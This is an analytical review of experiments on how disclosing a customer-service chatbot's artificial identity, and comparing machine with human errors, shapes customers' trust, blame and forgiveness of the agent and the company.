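In the first experiment, 201 people read a chat in which Leon finds the new meter and transfers the contract. Some had also read a warning from their landlord that, if the transfer failed, the public utility would supply their electricity at a much higher price. After the chat, half the participants read that Leon "was not a human person, but a chatbot". The other half read only that they could close the window.

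Everyone then rated Leon from 1 to 7 on seven statements. Two were about competence, such as whether Leon had the necessary skills. Two were about integrity, including whether Leon had handled the request fairly, and two were about benevolence, including whether Leon had made an effort. The last was about whether Leon was trustworthy. The trust score is the average of the seven ratings.

Among participants who hadn't read the landlord's warning, disclosure made almost no difference to trust (6.33 without it and 6.26 with it). Among those who had, trust was 6.56 without disclosure and 6.10 with it, a difference of 0.6 standard deviations. All of these participants had just seen Leon complete an important task, but those who knew it was a chatbot rated its competence 0.58 points lower, the largest difference among the three kinds of belief. They rated its benevolence 0.33 points lower and its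 integrity 0.29 points lower, though the difference in integrity was not statistically significant.

It is less certain that the landlord's warning made the difference. The test of whether the effect of disclosure depended on the stakes gave p = 0.085, above the usual threshold of 0.05. More than half of the apparent dependence came from participants who had not been told about Leon. The warning raised their trust by 0.23 points and lowered the trust of informed participants by only 0.16. Perhaps the uninformed participants were grateful to somebody who had saved them money. The stakes were also modest, since participants who read the warning rated the importance of the request at 5.38 out of 7, against 4.71 for the others. An experiment with medical or legal advice might give a clearer answer.

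### When Leon fails

The second experiment had 197 new participants, none of whom read the landlord's warning. Half of them read the successful chat, and half read the one in which Leon can't find the meter and gives up. Disclosure again came at the end.

| Rating of Leon (1 to 7) | Not told | Told | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust after success | 6.28 | 6.27 | −0.01 |
| Trust after failure | 3.55 | 4.06 | +0.51 |
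| Competence after failure | 3.13 | 3.12 | −0.01 |
| Integrity after failure | 3.77 | 4.58 | +0.81 |
| Benevolence after failure | 3.58 | 4.39 | +0.81 |

After the failure, participants who learned that Leon was a chatbot trusted it 0.36 standard deviations more than those who did not (p = 0.023). The failure itself had a much larger effect, lowering trust by 2.73 points among uninformed participants and 2.21 among informed ones. Disclosure therefore reduced the loss of trust by about a fifth.

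People thought better of Leon's motives but rated it just as incapable. The higher trust score is therefore closer to forgiveness, in that they held the failure against Leon less. It does not show that they would rely on Leon for the next request, and their trust did not become better calibrated.

Mozafari and colleagues suggest that disclosure works like an implicit apology. But everyone who read the failed chat had already seen Leon apologise, and the notice itself expressed no regret and promised nothing. Disclosure may instead have changed how people interpreted Leon's behaviour. Leon gives up without offering to fetch a colleague, and a clerk who did this would seem not to care, while a chatbot would seem to have reached its limits. This fits the questions, which were about whether Leon had been fair, receptive and willing to make an effort, not whether anyone had been honest about what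 Leon was.

Mozafari and colleagues cite a finding from Choi, Mattila and Bolton (2020) that supports this second explanation. After failures in how a service was delivered, people thought machine-like robots were warmer than humanlike ones, but equally competent. The pattern is the same as Leon's, although nobody had revealed anything about the robots. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by having someone other than the company reveal that Leon is a chatbot. The benefit should disappear if disclosure works as an apology, because the company would not have apologised, but remain if disclosure changes how people interpret Leon's behaviour.

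### How far to trust the Leon result

The result is weaker than it first appears, because the p-value of 0.023 is only for whether disclosure raised trust after a failure, not for whether disclosure works differently after a failure than after a success. The test of that difference, between an increase of 0.51 after a failure and a decrease of 0.01 after a success, gave p = 0.104. Based on the standard errors in the paper, the difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 1.2 points.

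The evidence is somewhat better for integrity and benevolence taken separately. The same calculation gives a difference of about 0.8 points for each, with a range that just excludes zero. Competence did not change, so including it in the trust score diluted the effect. But Mozafari and colleagues split the score only after the main analysis, so another experiment should confirm the pattern before anyone relies on it.

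Another problem is that many participants learned little from the disclosure that they had not already guessed. Mozafari and colleagues designed the chat to hide whether Leon was a person or a chatbot, but participants who were not told leaned strongly towards thinking it was a chatbot. Disclosure moved the average guess by only about half a point on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.2 points (from 3.02 to 1.83) in the first experiment, where Leon never failed. The samples differed, but failing may itself reveal that an agent is a chatbot, because people expect a clerk to find some way around a missing meter number.

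The experiment included few people who were sure they were talking to a human, and the effect could be larger among them. The uninformed group may also not be a neutral baseline, because someone who has guessed that Leon is a chatbot may resent not being told. If so, some of the 0.51 points reflects people penalizing the company for keeping quiet rather than rewarding it for openness.

Participants also rated who was responsible for the outcome, on a scale from 1 (myself) to 7 (my conversational partner). They held Leon more responsible for a failure (5.64) than for a success (4.97), and disclosure did not change this. The experiment was based on the theory that disclosure helps because it shows customers where the failure came from. If so, one would expect disclosure to change the responsibility ratings, but people who were told held Leon just as responsible and thought better of its motives.

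The responsibility question didn't let participants blame the energy company. A participant who thought "Leon is a bot, so this is the company's fault" would probably have chosen something near Leon's end of the scale. Participants may therefore have become less critical of Leon and more critical of the company, as the path model of blame predicts. The experiment can't show whether disclosure reduced blame overall, because it didn't measure blame of the company.

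The evidence about loyalty to the company is thin. Mozafari and colleagues asked participants whether they would stay with the energy provider, and estimated that disclosure after a failure made them slightly more willing to stay because they trusted Leon more. The estimate was 0.109, with a confidence interval that barely excludes zero (0.005 to 0.348). The estimate also depends on the assumption that trust in Leon causes loyalty to the company. The researchers randomized disclosure but not trust, and people who already like a company may be more inclined to trust its staff and chatbots.

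Participants in the experiment read screenshots and imagined being the customer, so they had not lost an evening or had to type the number twice themselves. Mozafari and colleagues recommend testing people in live chats. Neither of the two experiments tested a chatbot failing at an important request. Disclosure lowered trust when an important request succeeded and raised it when a less important one failed, so the results do not show whether it would raise or lower trust in the untested case.

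Mozafari and colleagues' advice to companies goes further than this evidence. They propose that a chatbot that cannot solve a problem should automatically reveal that it is artificial, so that the customer forgives it. But they did not compare this with disclosing at the start or handing the customer to a person. The tactic might also lose its effect with repeated use, because customers who meet several companies that admit to using a chatbot only when it fails will start to assume that every agent that doesn't disclose its identity is a chatbot. Mozafari and colleagues also doubt, on ethical and legal grounds, that companies can keep withholding a chatbot's identity.

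### Disclosure before the failure

Li, Zhang and Chang, in *The impact of prior chatbot identity disclosure on customer tolerance of service failures*, ran three experiments on disclosure made before anything has gone wrong, when it can't be an excuse. Customers who knew from the start that they were dealing with a chatbot tolerated its failure better than those who didn't. They also thought the chatbot more sincere and felt less disgust, and Li and colleagues attribute the extra tolerance to these two reactions. The company's explanation of the failure influenced how strongly disclosure affected both reactions.

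These results make it less likely that disclosure helps only by ending the customer's search for a cause. Disclosure at the start of a chat, before there was any failure to explain, still helped later. Customers may remember the disclosure and use it to explain the failure when it comes, or they may think better of an agent that was open with them. The rise in perceived sincerity suggests the second explanation. It also resembles the rise in perceived integrity and benevolence in Leon's case, although tolerance and trust are different measures and the sizes of the two effects can't be compared.

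More tolerance of a chatbot's errors can harm customers as well as help them. If the meter database lacks a whole street, complaints are one way the company finds out, so customers who don't complain because "it's only a bot" make it easier for the company to leave the database as it is. But customers also benefit from spending less of the day angry about a failure they cannot fix. To find out which effect matters more, researchers would have to measure whether people still report the error, ask for a human or claim compensation, as well as how they feel about the chatbot.

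Early disclosure also changes who is still there when the failure happens, an effect that an experiment with a fixed failure leaves out. In the freight calls, more drivers hung up when they knew the caller was artificial. A company that looked only at its remaining customers might find them tolerant because the intolerant ones had left. Experiments avoid this problem by keeping everyone to the end, but they may then overestimate how tolerant a company's full range of customers would be.

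Customers may also behave differently towards an agent they know to be a chatbot. One interviewee in *Understanding users' responses to disclosed vs. undisclosed customer service chatbots* (van der Goot, Koubayová and van Reijmersdal, 2024) explained that disclosure removed the need to be polite or to write complicated sentences. Simple chatbots handle simpler messages better, so disclosure might prevent some failures. This benefit would have been larger with the chatbots of 2021, when the interviews took place, than with current language models, which cope well with complicated sentences. An experiment in which everyone sees the same script would not measure this benefit.

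### Studies that found no effect

Two studies report that disclosure made no difference, but neither contradicts the results above. In the experiment by van der Goot and colleagues, 194 people typed complaints to Sara, a fictitious delivery company's working chatbot, about a pizza that had arrived late, cold and with the wrong topping. Sara apologised and offered a full refund. Half of the participants saw a greeting from Sara that included the words "a chatbot".

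The disclosure had no significant effect on how humanlike Sara seemed or how strongly participants felt they were dealing with a social being. It also did not significantly change what they thought Sara was. Of the participants who did not see the disclosure, 26.6% thought Sara was human, compared with 14% of those who did (p = 0.072).

The most likely reason is that most people missed the disclosure. Only 24% of the group that received it could later identify the greeting they had seen, while 55% chose the version without the word "chatbot". When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used a card and a permanent banner, almost everyone remembered the label. If disclosure affects only people who notice it, and a quarter do, an effect as large as the one in Leon's case would shrink from 0.36 to about 0.09 standard deviations across the whole group. With 194 people, the experiment could reliably detect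 only effects of about 0.4 or more, so it would almost certainly have missed this one.

Sara also corrected the delivery company's mistake rather than making one of her own. In the eight interviews that preceded the experiment, people kept mentioning the refund, and one said, "She still helped me, even though it's a machine." Van der Goot and colleagues did not measure trust or blame, and they recommend repeating the comparison with a chatbot that fails to help. Their experiment does show that a company can disclose that an agent is artificial in a way that few customers notice, which matters for any law that requires only the word "chatbot".

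Seven of the eight interviewees had decided that Sara was not human before they saw any disclosure. They cited its fast answers and perfect grammar, but also its misunderstandings and repeated questions, which supports the suspicion that Leon's failure helped reveal that Leon was artificial. If errors reveal an agent's identity, experiments on failure will tend to underestimate the effect of disclosure on people who don't already know, because few people in the uninformed group will stay unaware for long.

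The other null result comes from a Tilburg University master's thesis, which deserves less weight than the published experiments. *The Impact of GenAI-Disclosure on the Evaluation of Chatbot Conversations* (De Kock, 2025) compared a customer service agent that introduced itself as a "chatbot based on ChatGPT" with one that introduced itself as a "chatbot". Mentioning ChatGPT made no difference to trust, to perceived expertise or to how far the conversation fell short of expectations. Both introductions told participants that the agent was artificial, so the thesis tested only whether people care what kind of chatbot they are talking to.

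Unlike the better-known experiments, de Kock's thesis measured trust before the introduction, after it, and again after the conversation. Trust rose after the introduction in both groups. It rose again if the conversation went well, and fell significantly if the chatbot made errors. Measurements like these would show whether a disclosed agent loses less trust after an error or just starts with less. Neither of the Leon experiments can show this, because participants rated Leon only once, at the end.

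De Kock also distinguishes errors by how easily people can spot them. A chatbot may reply that it doesn't understand, as Leon more or less does. It may misunderstand the question and give a true answer to a different one, which was the kind of error in the thesis. Or it may invent a plausible answer, which customers will recognize as false only if they already know the truth or check. People can't forgive an error they haven't noticed, so experiments on forgiveness have concentrated on visible errors. Current language models more often make invisible ones. For those errors, disclosure would have to help mainly by making people check.

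### Finding out by accident

The Leon experiments tested disclosure by the company after a failure, and Li and colleagues tested disclosure before one. No experiment seems to have tested the remaining case, in which the company says nothing, the chatbot fails, and customers find out on their own that it was artificial.

Interviews suggest that presenting a chatbot as human could go badly. *When chatbots fail* analyses interviews with 23 people about chatbots that had let them down. The failures included "fake humanity", not understanding the question, asking for too much personal information and passing customers badly to human staff. The interviewees recalled anger, frustration, betrayal and a feeling of passive defeat. Some coped by looking for support or trying to solve the problem, while others accepted the failure or withdrew. The interviews show that some customers regard pretending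 to be human as a failure in itself, but they can't show how much of the betrayal it caused, since these people had suffered other failures too.

Customers who discover that they are talking to a chatbot don't necessarily get angry if it does its job. Most of the people whom van der Goot and colleagues interviewed had worked out that Sara was a chatbot, and they still liked it because it gave them their money back. A customer who has lost an hour and received nothing may feel quite differently about the discovery. That customer can blame the company for both the concealment and the failure, and each could make the other seem worse.

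The closest experimental evidence is about people who use AI in their work. Schilke and Reimann found that trust in these people fell further when a third party exposed their AI use than when they admitted it. The same might be true of companies with chatbots, but the comparison is loose, because a colleague caught using AI may look lazy as well as secretive, while a company caught using a chatbot may seem to have been saving money at the customer's expense.

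| When the customer finds out | Evidence | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Before the failure | Three experiments by Li and colleagues | More tolerance, more perceived sincerity, less disgust |
| After the failure, from the company | One experiment by Mozafari and colleagues | Better opinion of motives, same opinion of ability |
| After the failure, by accident | Interviews in *When chatbots fail* | Some people count fake humanity as a failure; no estimate of its effect |

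These results don't show whether early or late disclosure is better. Li and colleagues compared early disclosure with none, and Mozafari and colleagues compared late disclosure with none. Each found a benefit, but on different measures and with different failures. A proper test would show four groups the same failing chat. The company would tell one group at the start that the agent was a chatbot, and tell another after the failure. A third group would discover this for themselves, for example from a stray line of code in a reply, and the fourth would never find out. If late disclosure did better than no disclosure but worse than early disclosure, companies would have no reason to wait for a failure.

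### How people explain the errors of a known chatbot

Knowing that a chatbot made an error doesn't tell people why it happened. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, asked 162 people about errors by a chatbot that was openly artificial. Participants read three conversations between the chatbot and a user called Alice. In one, the chatbot gets the time of a reservation wrong because of a time zone. In another, it cites an article on mindfulness that doesn't exist. In the third, Alice says she likes solving problems and working in teams, the chatbot suggests nursing or teaching, and she asks whether it would have said the same to a boy.

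Few participants thought that a chatbot could be responsible for what it does. They rated its control over its actions and their consequences at an average of 2.53 out of 7. When Ashktorab and colleagues asked for reasons, 39% of participants described chatbots as mere code that cannot act by itself, and about 30% said that a machine without consciousness can't be held accountable. A similar share assigned responsibility to the people who build and use chatbots, but many of the others explained only why the chatbot wasn't responsible. This is worrying for accountability, because people can excuse the machine without asking who should answer for the error.

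About 12% of participants blamed the wrong reservation time on user error, such as unclear instructions, and 10% said the same of the career advice. Others attributed the career advice to the chatbot's programming (12%) or its training data (9%). For the invented citation, participants most often said that such errors are a known limitation of AI, or that their future trust would depend on how the chatbot performed.

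People did not become much angrier about one error than another. Average ratings on a scale that combined anger with refusal to use the chatbot again ranged from 3.27 for the career advice to 3.69 for the invented citation, and the differences were not statistically significant. But people were significantly more willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after the wrong reservation time than after either of the other errors. Attribution theory would predict this, because forgetting a time zone looks like a slip that the chatbot can avoid next time, while inventing sources or stereotyping women looks like a lasting fault.

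One participant said of the invented citation, "I wouldn't be angry at the chatbot because it's one mistake," but would probably stop using the chatbot, expecting it to make another. Attribution theory predicts this mix of forgiveness and distrust toward a disclosed agent, and the reaction is sensible if the fault lasts. Ashktorab and colleagues would have misjudged this participant if they had asked only about anger or only about future use.

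### What a chatbot's apology is worth

After each error, the chatbot apologised and corrected itself. Participants chose between pairs of apologies, with the same correction following each. The rote version was "I'm sorry." The explanatory version added a cause, such as failing to account for the time zone. The empathic version acknowledged the effect on Alice, such as the inconvenience of a reservation mix-up.

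People preferred explanatory apologies overall and liked rote ones least. Half of those who chose an explanatory apology said they valued the explanation itself. The notice "Your conversational partner was a chatbot" also explains something about Leon's failure, but it would be a poor explanation by the standard of these apologies. It suggests why Leon might have failed, but the customer still wouldn't know what went wrong with the meter number or what to do now.

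An explanation can also sound like an excuse. In its explanatory apology for the career advice, the chatbot blamed stereotypes in its training data. People preferred the empathic apology, in which it admitted that biased advice can unfairly limit someone's choices. Of those who rejected an explanatory apology in any of the three conversations, 12% complained that it made excuses or shifted the blame. The same objection could apply to a company that answers a complaint with "that was our chatbot".

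For the invented citation, people had no clear preference. In the explanatory apology, the chatbot said that it answers from patterns in its training data and can't check facts as it writes. This was informative, but it also implied that the next citation could be invented too. Customers might find such an apology less comforting but more useful, because it gives them a reason to check.

These results are limited as evidence about disclosure. In the experiment by Ashktorab and colleagues, no group thought the chatbot was human, and the chatbot apologised in every conversation. The experiment therefore shows which apologies people prefer from a chatbot they know is artificial, but not whether an apology makes people blame the chatbot less or whether the same words would work better from a human. Every conversation also ended with the chatbot fixing its mistake and Alice thanking it, whereas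 Leon's customer was left without electricity under the right contract.

How human an agent seems may affect which explanation works. Ashktorab and colleagues cite a study by Kim and Song in which humanlike agents regained more trust by blaming themselves for an error, and machine-like agents by blaming their surroundings. Disclosure might have a similar effect if it makes an agent seem more like a machine. If so, once Leon was disclosed as a chatbot, it would regain more trust by saying that the database is incomplete than by saying that it made a mistake. If true, that explanation would also be more useful, because it would tell the customer that trying again won't help.

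Disclosure can also make an apology less convincing. Some of van der Goot and colleagues' interviewees liked Sara slightly less once they knew it was a chatbot, because they thought its apologies were scripted and less sincere. *When customers know it's AI* reports an experiment on this problem in online food delivery. Participants evaluated identical replies to routine and emotionally charged complaints, with or without being told whether a human or an AI had written the replies. They thought the AI was competent in routine cases but reacted negatively to its human-sounding language in emotionally charged ones, especially after disclosure.

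This only appears to conflict with the Leon result. Leon was brief, claimed no feelings and dealt with a routine request, so disclosure exposed no false sympathy. Disclosure can do more damage when an agent has written that it completely understands how upset the customer must be. In the experiment by Ashktorab and colleagues, participants knew from the start that the agent was artificial, and only about 2% of those who rejected an empathic apology complained of simulated emotions. Sympathetic words from a machine may bother people less when they never believed a human wrote them.

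## Experiments comparing errors by machines with errors by people

In the Leon experiments, everyone who judged the failure was judging a chatbot, whether they knew it or not. The experiments therefore can't show whether participants would have judged a human clerk more or less harshly for the same mistake. To test this, researchers give all participants the same account of a failure, but tell some that a machine caused it and others that a person did.

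Participants in these experiments know whether a machine or a person made the error, so the difference between the groups is larger than the effect disclosure would have on the judgement of customers who already suspect a bot.

### Less blame for the machine, more for the company

Belanche, Casaló and colleagues (2020), in *Robots or frontline employees?*, asked 331 people in the US to imagine dealing with a hotel's reception desk. Participants saw a picture of either a human receptionist or Pepper, a humanoid robot, and read about an encounter that went well or badly. They rated how responsible the receptionist was for the result, how responsible the hotel was, and how likely something similar was to happen there again.

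| Rating after a failure | Robot | Human | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receptionist responsible (out of 5) | 3.09 | 3.95 | −0.86 |
| Hotel responsible (out of 5) | 4.42 | 4.12 | +0.30 |
| Likely to happen again (out of 7) | 6.21 | 5.68 | +0.53 |

Participants held the robot much less responsible than the human, and held the hotel somewhat more responsible when it had used a robot. When the encounter went well, none of the three differences was statistically significant. The hotel result is the least certain, because there was no clear evidence that a failure widened that gap.

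Participants expected good service to continue whether the receptionist was human or artificial, with an average rating of 6.38 for both. After a failure, they gave only the human the benefit of the doubt, as attribution theory predicts. This was also reasonable because the question was about the hotel, and a returning guest might well meet a different clerk but would probably meet the same software.

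In a second experiment, 229 people read about a restaurant where the service failed. The waiter was a human, a robot that repeated simple routines, or a robot that could analyse and adapt. Participants rated the chance of another failure at 5.43 for the human, 6.25 for the simple robot and 5.94 for the adaptive one. They rated the restaurant's responsibility at 3.63, 3.99 and 3.84 respectively, but only the gap between the human and the simple robot was statistically significant, and a test of all three groups together showed no clear difference. The two experiments therefore give stronger evidence that people expect a machine's failure to recur than that they shift responsibility to the company.

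Blame also seems to shift to the company when a chatbot fails. In *Rage Against the Machine*, Pavone, Munzel and Meyer-Waarden (2023) ran three experiments on failed service, the first of which compared a chatbot with a human agent. Customers blamed the company more when the chatbot had failed, and they mainly felt frustrated. In an explanation that fits the path model of blame, Pavone and colleagues argue that customers held the company responsible, rather than the chatbot, because they thought the chatbot had no intentions and no control over events.

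People may also blame themselves. In *Users taking the blame?*, Meyer, Schwede and colleagues (2023), including the researchers behind the Leon experiments, tested how patients divide responsibility for what a medical robot does. In one of two experiments, 249 people imagined asking a robot at a dermatologist's practice to recommend a treatment. The robot either recommended one, failed to do so, or failed and handed the patient over to a human.

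| Responsibility (out of 7) | Success | Failure | Failure, then human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 3.65 | 2.07 | 2.79 |
| Robot | 4.63 | 5.03 | 4.36 |
| Practice | 4.61 | 5.66 | 5.04 |

Patients took some credit when the robot succeeded and much less responsibility when it failed, which psychologists call a self-serving bias. Failure raised the responsibility patients assigned to the practice by one point, but the increase for the robot was small and not statistically significant. After a human stepped in, patients blamed both the robot and the practice less.

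Meyer and colleagues did not include a human receptionist who failed, so their experiment can't show that the robot's failure hurt the practice more than an employee's would have. They cite a direct comparison by Leo and Huh (2020), in which people blamed the company more and the agent less when a robot failed than when a person did. They also report an exception to the self-serving bias. In *Service Robots*, by Jörling, Böhm and Paluch, people took more responsibility for bad results than for good ones, especially when they felt that the robot was theirs, which few customers would feel about a company's chatbot.

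### Brands punished less for an algorithm's error

Srinivasan and Abi came to what looks like the opposite conclusion. In their first study, 403 people read about an investment company. Some read that either a financial algorithm or a financial manager had made an error that lost customers' money. Their average opinion of the company was 4.55 if the algorithm was at fault and 3.63 if the manager was. Others read only that the company used algorithms or employees to reduce its clients' risks. Their average opinions were 5.55 and 5.31, a difference that was not statistically significant. The leniency toward the company after an algorithm's error therefore did not come from a general liking for companies that use algorithms.

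For customers who are already 70% sure the agent is artificial, the 0.92-point gap after an error implies that disclosure would raise their opinion of the company by only about 0.28 points (0.3 × 0.92).

Srinivasan and Abi also measured behaviour. In one experiment, 157 people read that an electronics company had advertised a Covid-19 charity appeal with a slogan about destroying "the Chinese Virus", then apologised and changed it. Participants could give up to 150 cents of their own pay to the appeal. They gave an average of 20.7 cents if an algorithm had designed the advertisement and 7.8 cents if managers had.

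This is weak evidence of forgiveness. The money went to the World Health Organization, so a donation is only an indirect sign of what someone thought of the company. The amounts also varied so much that a few generous people could have produced much of the gap. Participants also doubted the cover story. When asked how far a human at the company had caused the error, those who had read about an algorithm gave an average of 5.81 out of 7, compared with 6.29 in the other group. Almost everyone seems to have believed that people were behind the slogan, yet mentioning an algorithm still made a difference, perhaps because it gave the managers an excuse.

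A laboratory experiment gives better evidence, because the participants experienced the error themselves. In it, 177 students typed out a newspaper article, and the administrator then told them that the computer had failed to record their work. The administrator blamed the glitch on either an algorithm or a human, and asked whether they would do the task again. In the algorithm group, 64.3% agreed, compared with 42.1% in the human group.

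This result fits poorly with the finding that people expect machines to repeat their failures, since retyping an article makes little sense if the computer will lose it again. The word "glitch" may have suggested a temporary fault. The students may also have been responding to the administrator's request without thinking much about the risk. In another experiment, people volunteered more career advice to a website after an algorithm's mistake than after an employee's, but that result deserves less weight because the averages in the paper are inconsistent with one another.

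### How much perceived agency explains

Srinivasan and Abi explained the leniency by proposing that people see an algorithm as having less agency than a person, so they assign less responsibility for its error and think better of the brand. To test this, they told 251 people about a recall of 4.8 million Fiat Chrysler vehicles with defective cruise control. Half read that an algorithm at the company had made the mistake, and half read that employees had.

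As predicted, participants on average rated the algorithm lower than the employees on agency (3.65 versus 4.87) and responsibility for the harm (4.53 versus 5.11), and rated the brand higher after the algorithm's error (4.59) than after the employees' error (4.17).

A mediation analysis divides such a gap among the routes that could have produced it. For each route, the researcher estimates how strongly each step predicts the next, then multiplies the estimates. The contribution of the whole chain, for example, is the difference in agency (1.22 points), times the increase in responsibility that goes with a point of agency (0.39), times the change in brand opinion that goes with a point of responsibility (−0.28). This comes to about −0.13. The paper's coefficients imply these contributions to the brand's rating when employees were at fault instead of an algorithm:

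| Route | Change in opinion of the brand |
|---|---|
| More agency, and therefore more responsibility | −0.13 |
| More responsibility, regardless of agency | −0.03 |
| More agency, regardless of responsibility | +0.38 |
| Everything else | −0.63 |
| Total (before rounding) | −0.42 |

The chain is statistically significant, but it accounts for only about a third of the gap. Agency also had a larger effect in the other direction. With responsibility held constant, people who saw more agency in whoever made the error liked the brand better. Together, the two routes through agency would have made people kinder to the brand after a human error than after a machine's, so most of the leniency must have come from something the researchers did not measure. Srinivasan and Abi acknowledge that the mediation is partial and that other processes may be involved.

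One possible explanation is that readers take a mistake by employees as a sign of carelessness or bad management at the company, but see a mistake by an algorithm as a technical problem any company could have. If so, the brand's protection depends more on what readers believe about its staff than on what they believe about the minds of machines.

### Whether leniency towards the machine protects the company

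The researchers all found that people hold a machine less responsible than a human, but they differ on how this affects the company. In the experiments by Belanche and colleagues and by Pavone and colleagues, people shifted the blame they withheld from the machine to the company. Srinivasan and Abi assume instead that blame for an employee or a machine carries over to the company, so the company suffers less when people blame the machine less.

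Both processes can operate at once. Suppose that every point of blame on an agent costs the company a fraction *s* of a point, in addition to the blame that customers place on the company directly. In the hotel, replacing the human with a robot took 0.86 points of responsibility off the receptionist and put 0.30 on the hotel. The hotel's total changes by

0.30 − 0.86*s*

Using the robot reduces the blame on the hotel if *s*, the share of an employee's blame that carries over to the company, is above about 0.35, and increases it if *s* is lower. In the restaurant, the simple robot lowered blame on the waiter by only 0.29 points and raised blame on the restaurant by 0.36, so it would have increased the blame on the company even if all the blame on a waiter carried over. For the adaptive robot, the figures were 0.41 and 0.21, which puts the threshold at about 0.5. Ratings from a few hundred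 people aren't enough to estimate these thresholds precisely, but they show that whether a robot protects the company can depend on how closely customers identify the culprit with the company.

Differences in who the human at fault was may account for much of the disagreement. In the experiments by Srinivasan and Abi, the humans were mostly managers or unnamed employees, whom readers could easily equate with the company. "Fiat Chrysler employees made a mistake" is nearly the same statement as "Fiat Chrysler made a mistake". The human in the hotel was a single, identifiable receptionist, and a guest can be annoyed with her and still think well of the hotel. If so, people would blame a company less for a machine's error than for a manager's, but more than for a receptionist's, because the receptionist could take the blame herself. Nobody appears to have tested this by comparing a machine with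 both a manager and a receptionist.

The researchers also measured different things, which matters because a guest could hold a hotel fully responsible for its robot and still prefer that hotel to one with rude staff. Belanche and colleagues asked who was responsible but not whether participants disliked the hotel or would avoid it. Srinivasan and Abi asked what people thought of the brand but not how much they blamed the algorithm, its designer and the company that chose to use it, a distinction the researchers leave for later research.

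There is some evidence against that reconciliation. In *Human vs. robot service provider agents in service failures*, Huang and Lo (2025) summarise work by Arikan and colleagues (2023), who found that customers held the company more accountable when the agent was less humanlike. Customers who attributed the failure to the company were also less forgiving and less satisfied. If so, the company does lose goodwill when responsibility shifts to it.

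Two other explanations for the conflict, who was harmed and how severely, are less convincing. The students who lost their own typing were lenient, so leniency is not limited to harm to others, even though most participants in Srinivasan and Abi's experiments read about other people's losses and guests in the hotel experiment imagined their own. Leniency also appeared after failures as different as unsaved typing and defective cars, so no simple threshold of severity separates the two sets of results. Srinivasan and Abi did not test disasters such as the Boeing 737 Max crashes, for which they expect extremely negative reactions whoever is at fault.

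The effect of disclosure on the reputation of Leon's energy company would depend on what customers had believed before. A customer who had pictured one incompetent clerk might turn against the company after learning that it had used a bot. Someone who already thought the whole company was careless might think slightly better of it.

### Features that remove the leniency

Srinivasan and Abi tested four features that might make an algorithm seem more human and so reduce the leniency:

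- An investment company's algorithm had the name Charles.
- Twitter's algorithm, which had shown people offensive tweets, learned from past data.
- A university's algorithm had wrongly rejected Asian American applicants after misjudging their personalities, which is a subjective task, or after using incorrect test scores, which is an objective one.
- A fashion retailer's algorithm had sold customers expensive clothes that didn't suit them, either after working with them on the choice or after choosing alone.

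The table shows how much better people thought of the organisation when an algorithm was at fault than when humans were. A negative number means they judged the organisation more harshly for the algorithm's error.

| Feature | Leniency without it | Leniency with it |
|---|---|---|
| Human name | +0.62 | +0.11 |
| Machine learning | +0.56 | +0.01 |
| Subjective task | +0.47 | −0.52 |
| Interaction with the customer | +0.45 | −0.07 |

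Any one of the features was enough to remove the leniency. The human name also reduced donations to a food charity through the investment company. Participants offered an average of 205 out of a possible 500 cents after an error by the unnamed algorithm, 160 after an error by the algorithm named Charles, and 157 after an error by a human.

The reversal for subjective tasks was statistically significant. Srinivasan and Abi argue that judging personality requires intuition, so people see more of a mind in an algorithm that does it. It seems at least as likely that people thought the university should never have let an algorithm judge an applicant's courage or kindness. Under the path model of blame, the university would then deserve blame for a decision it could easily have avoided, even if the algorithm was mindless.

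The features clearly changed people's opinions, but it is less clear that they did so by making the algorithm seem human. When asked how far a human had caused the investment error, participants gave average ratings of 4.26 for Charles and 4.15 for the unnamed algorithm. The difference between the learning and ordinary Twitter algorithms was also not statistically significant. These questions were about the source of the error and may not measure how much of a mind people saw in the algorithm, but the answers give the explanation little support.

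Customers may also think a system that learns is less likely to repeat a mistake, yet still blame the company for it. In the restaurant experiment by Belanche and colleagues, people thought the adaptive robot was somewhat less likely than the simple one to repeat its failure. A company that advertises its chatbot's ability to learn might get more repeat customers but less leniency when the chatbot makes a mistake.

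Current customer service chatbots typically have all four features, since they often have human names, learned from data, handle requests that need judgement, and hold a conversation. If the results carry over, people would probably punish a company about as much for its chatbot's error as for an employee's, and more when the task calls for human judgement. Mercieca and Castillo (2026), in *Who is to blame when AI fails?*, likewise note that humanlike design raises customers' expectations of a chatbot's competence and accountability.

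The leniency may last longer than that. Srinivasan and Abi varied one feature at a time, in written accounts of systems that predate current language models, so the effect of combining the features is unknown. Participants in the 2025 experiment by Ashktorab and colleagues still thought a conversational chatbot had little control, and people thought better of Leon's motives once they knew it was artificial, despite its human name. However, neither result shows leniency towards the company.

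### Anger at humanlike chatbots

Customers often contact a company because something has gone wrong, so they may already be angry when the chat begins. Huang and Lo report that Crolic and colleagues (2022) found that a humanlike chatbot made angry customers less satisfied, lowered their opinion of the company and made them less willing to buy from it again. It did not have these effects on customers who were not angry.

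An average over all customers would hide the harm a humanlike chatbot does to those with a complaint. A company could test a friendly, named chatbot on routine questions, find that everyone liked it, and then lose customers by using it for complaints. One likely reason for the harm is that a humanlike manner leads customers to expect more help than they get, and those who are already angry are less willing to overlook the shortfall.

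In other studies, people reacted better to failures by machines that seemed humanlike. Huang and Lo also summarise Barone and colleagues (2024), who found that people judged a failed self-service machine more kindly when it was presented as a robot rather than an automatic machine. Yam and colleagues (2021) found that a robot's failure reduced satisfaction less when people thought the robot could feel. Pavone and colleagues suggest that humanlike visual features might reduce the blame on the company, whereas naming the algorithm Charles made people think worse of the company.

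These conflicts resemble the one over companies. A human face makes a machine a more plausible culprit, which helps the company if customers blame the machine instead of the company, but hurts it if blame spreads from the machine to the company. Mind perception theory also distinguishes the ability to feel from agency, so people might sympathize with a robot that seems vulnerable but blame one that seems clever.

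In a small test of how patients assign blame, Meyer and colleagues gave some medical robots a face and a warm manner, and others a plain display and a manner that stressed competence. When a human had corrected the failure, patients held the warm robot less responsible than the one that stressed competence (4.00 against 4.73, a marginally significant difference). The two groups held the practice almost equally responsible (5.06 and 5.03), so the warm design may have made patients more forgiving only of the robot. When nobody corrected the failure, the design did not change how much responsibility patients took on themselves.

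### Bad manners and missing rooms

People also forgive machines more easily for some failures than for others. Huang and Lo tested this in May 2023 with 396 people, mostly in China, who imagined checking in at a hotel. The receptionist was a human, a humanlike robot or a machine-like robot. In the process failure, the guest waited in a long queue, and then a passionless receptionist addressed them as the wrong gender. In the outcome failure, the reserved room was unavailable.

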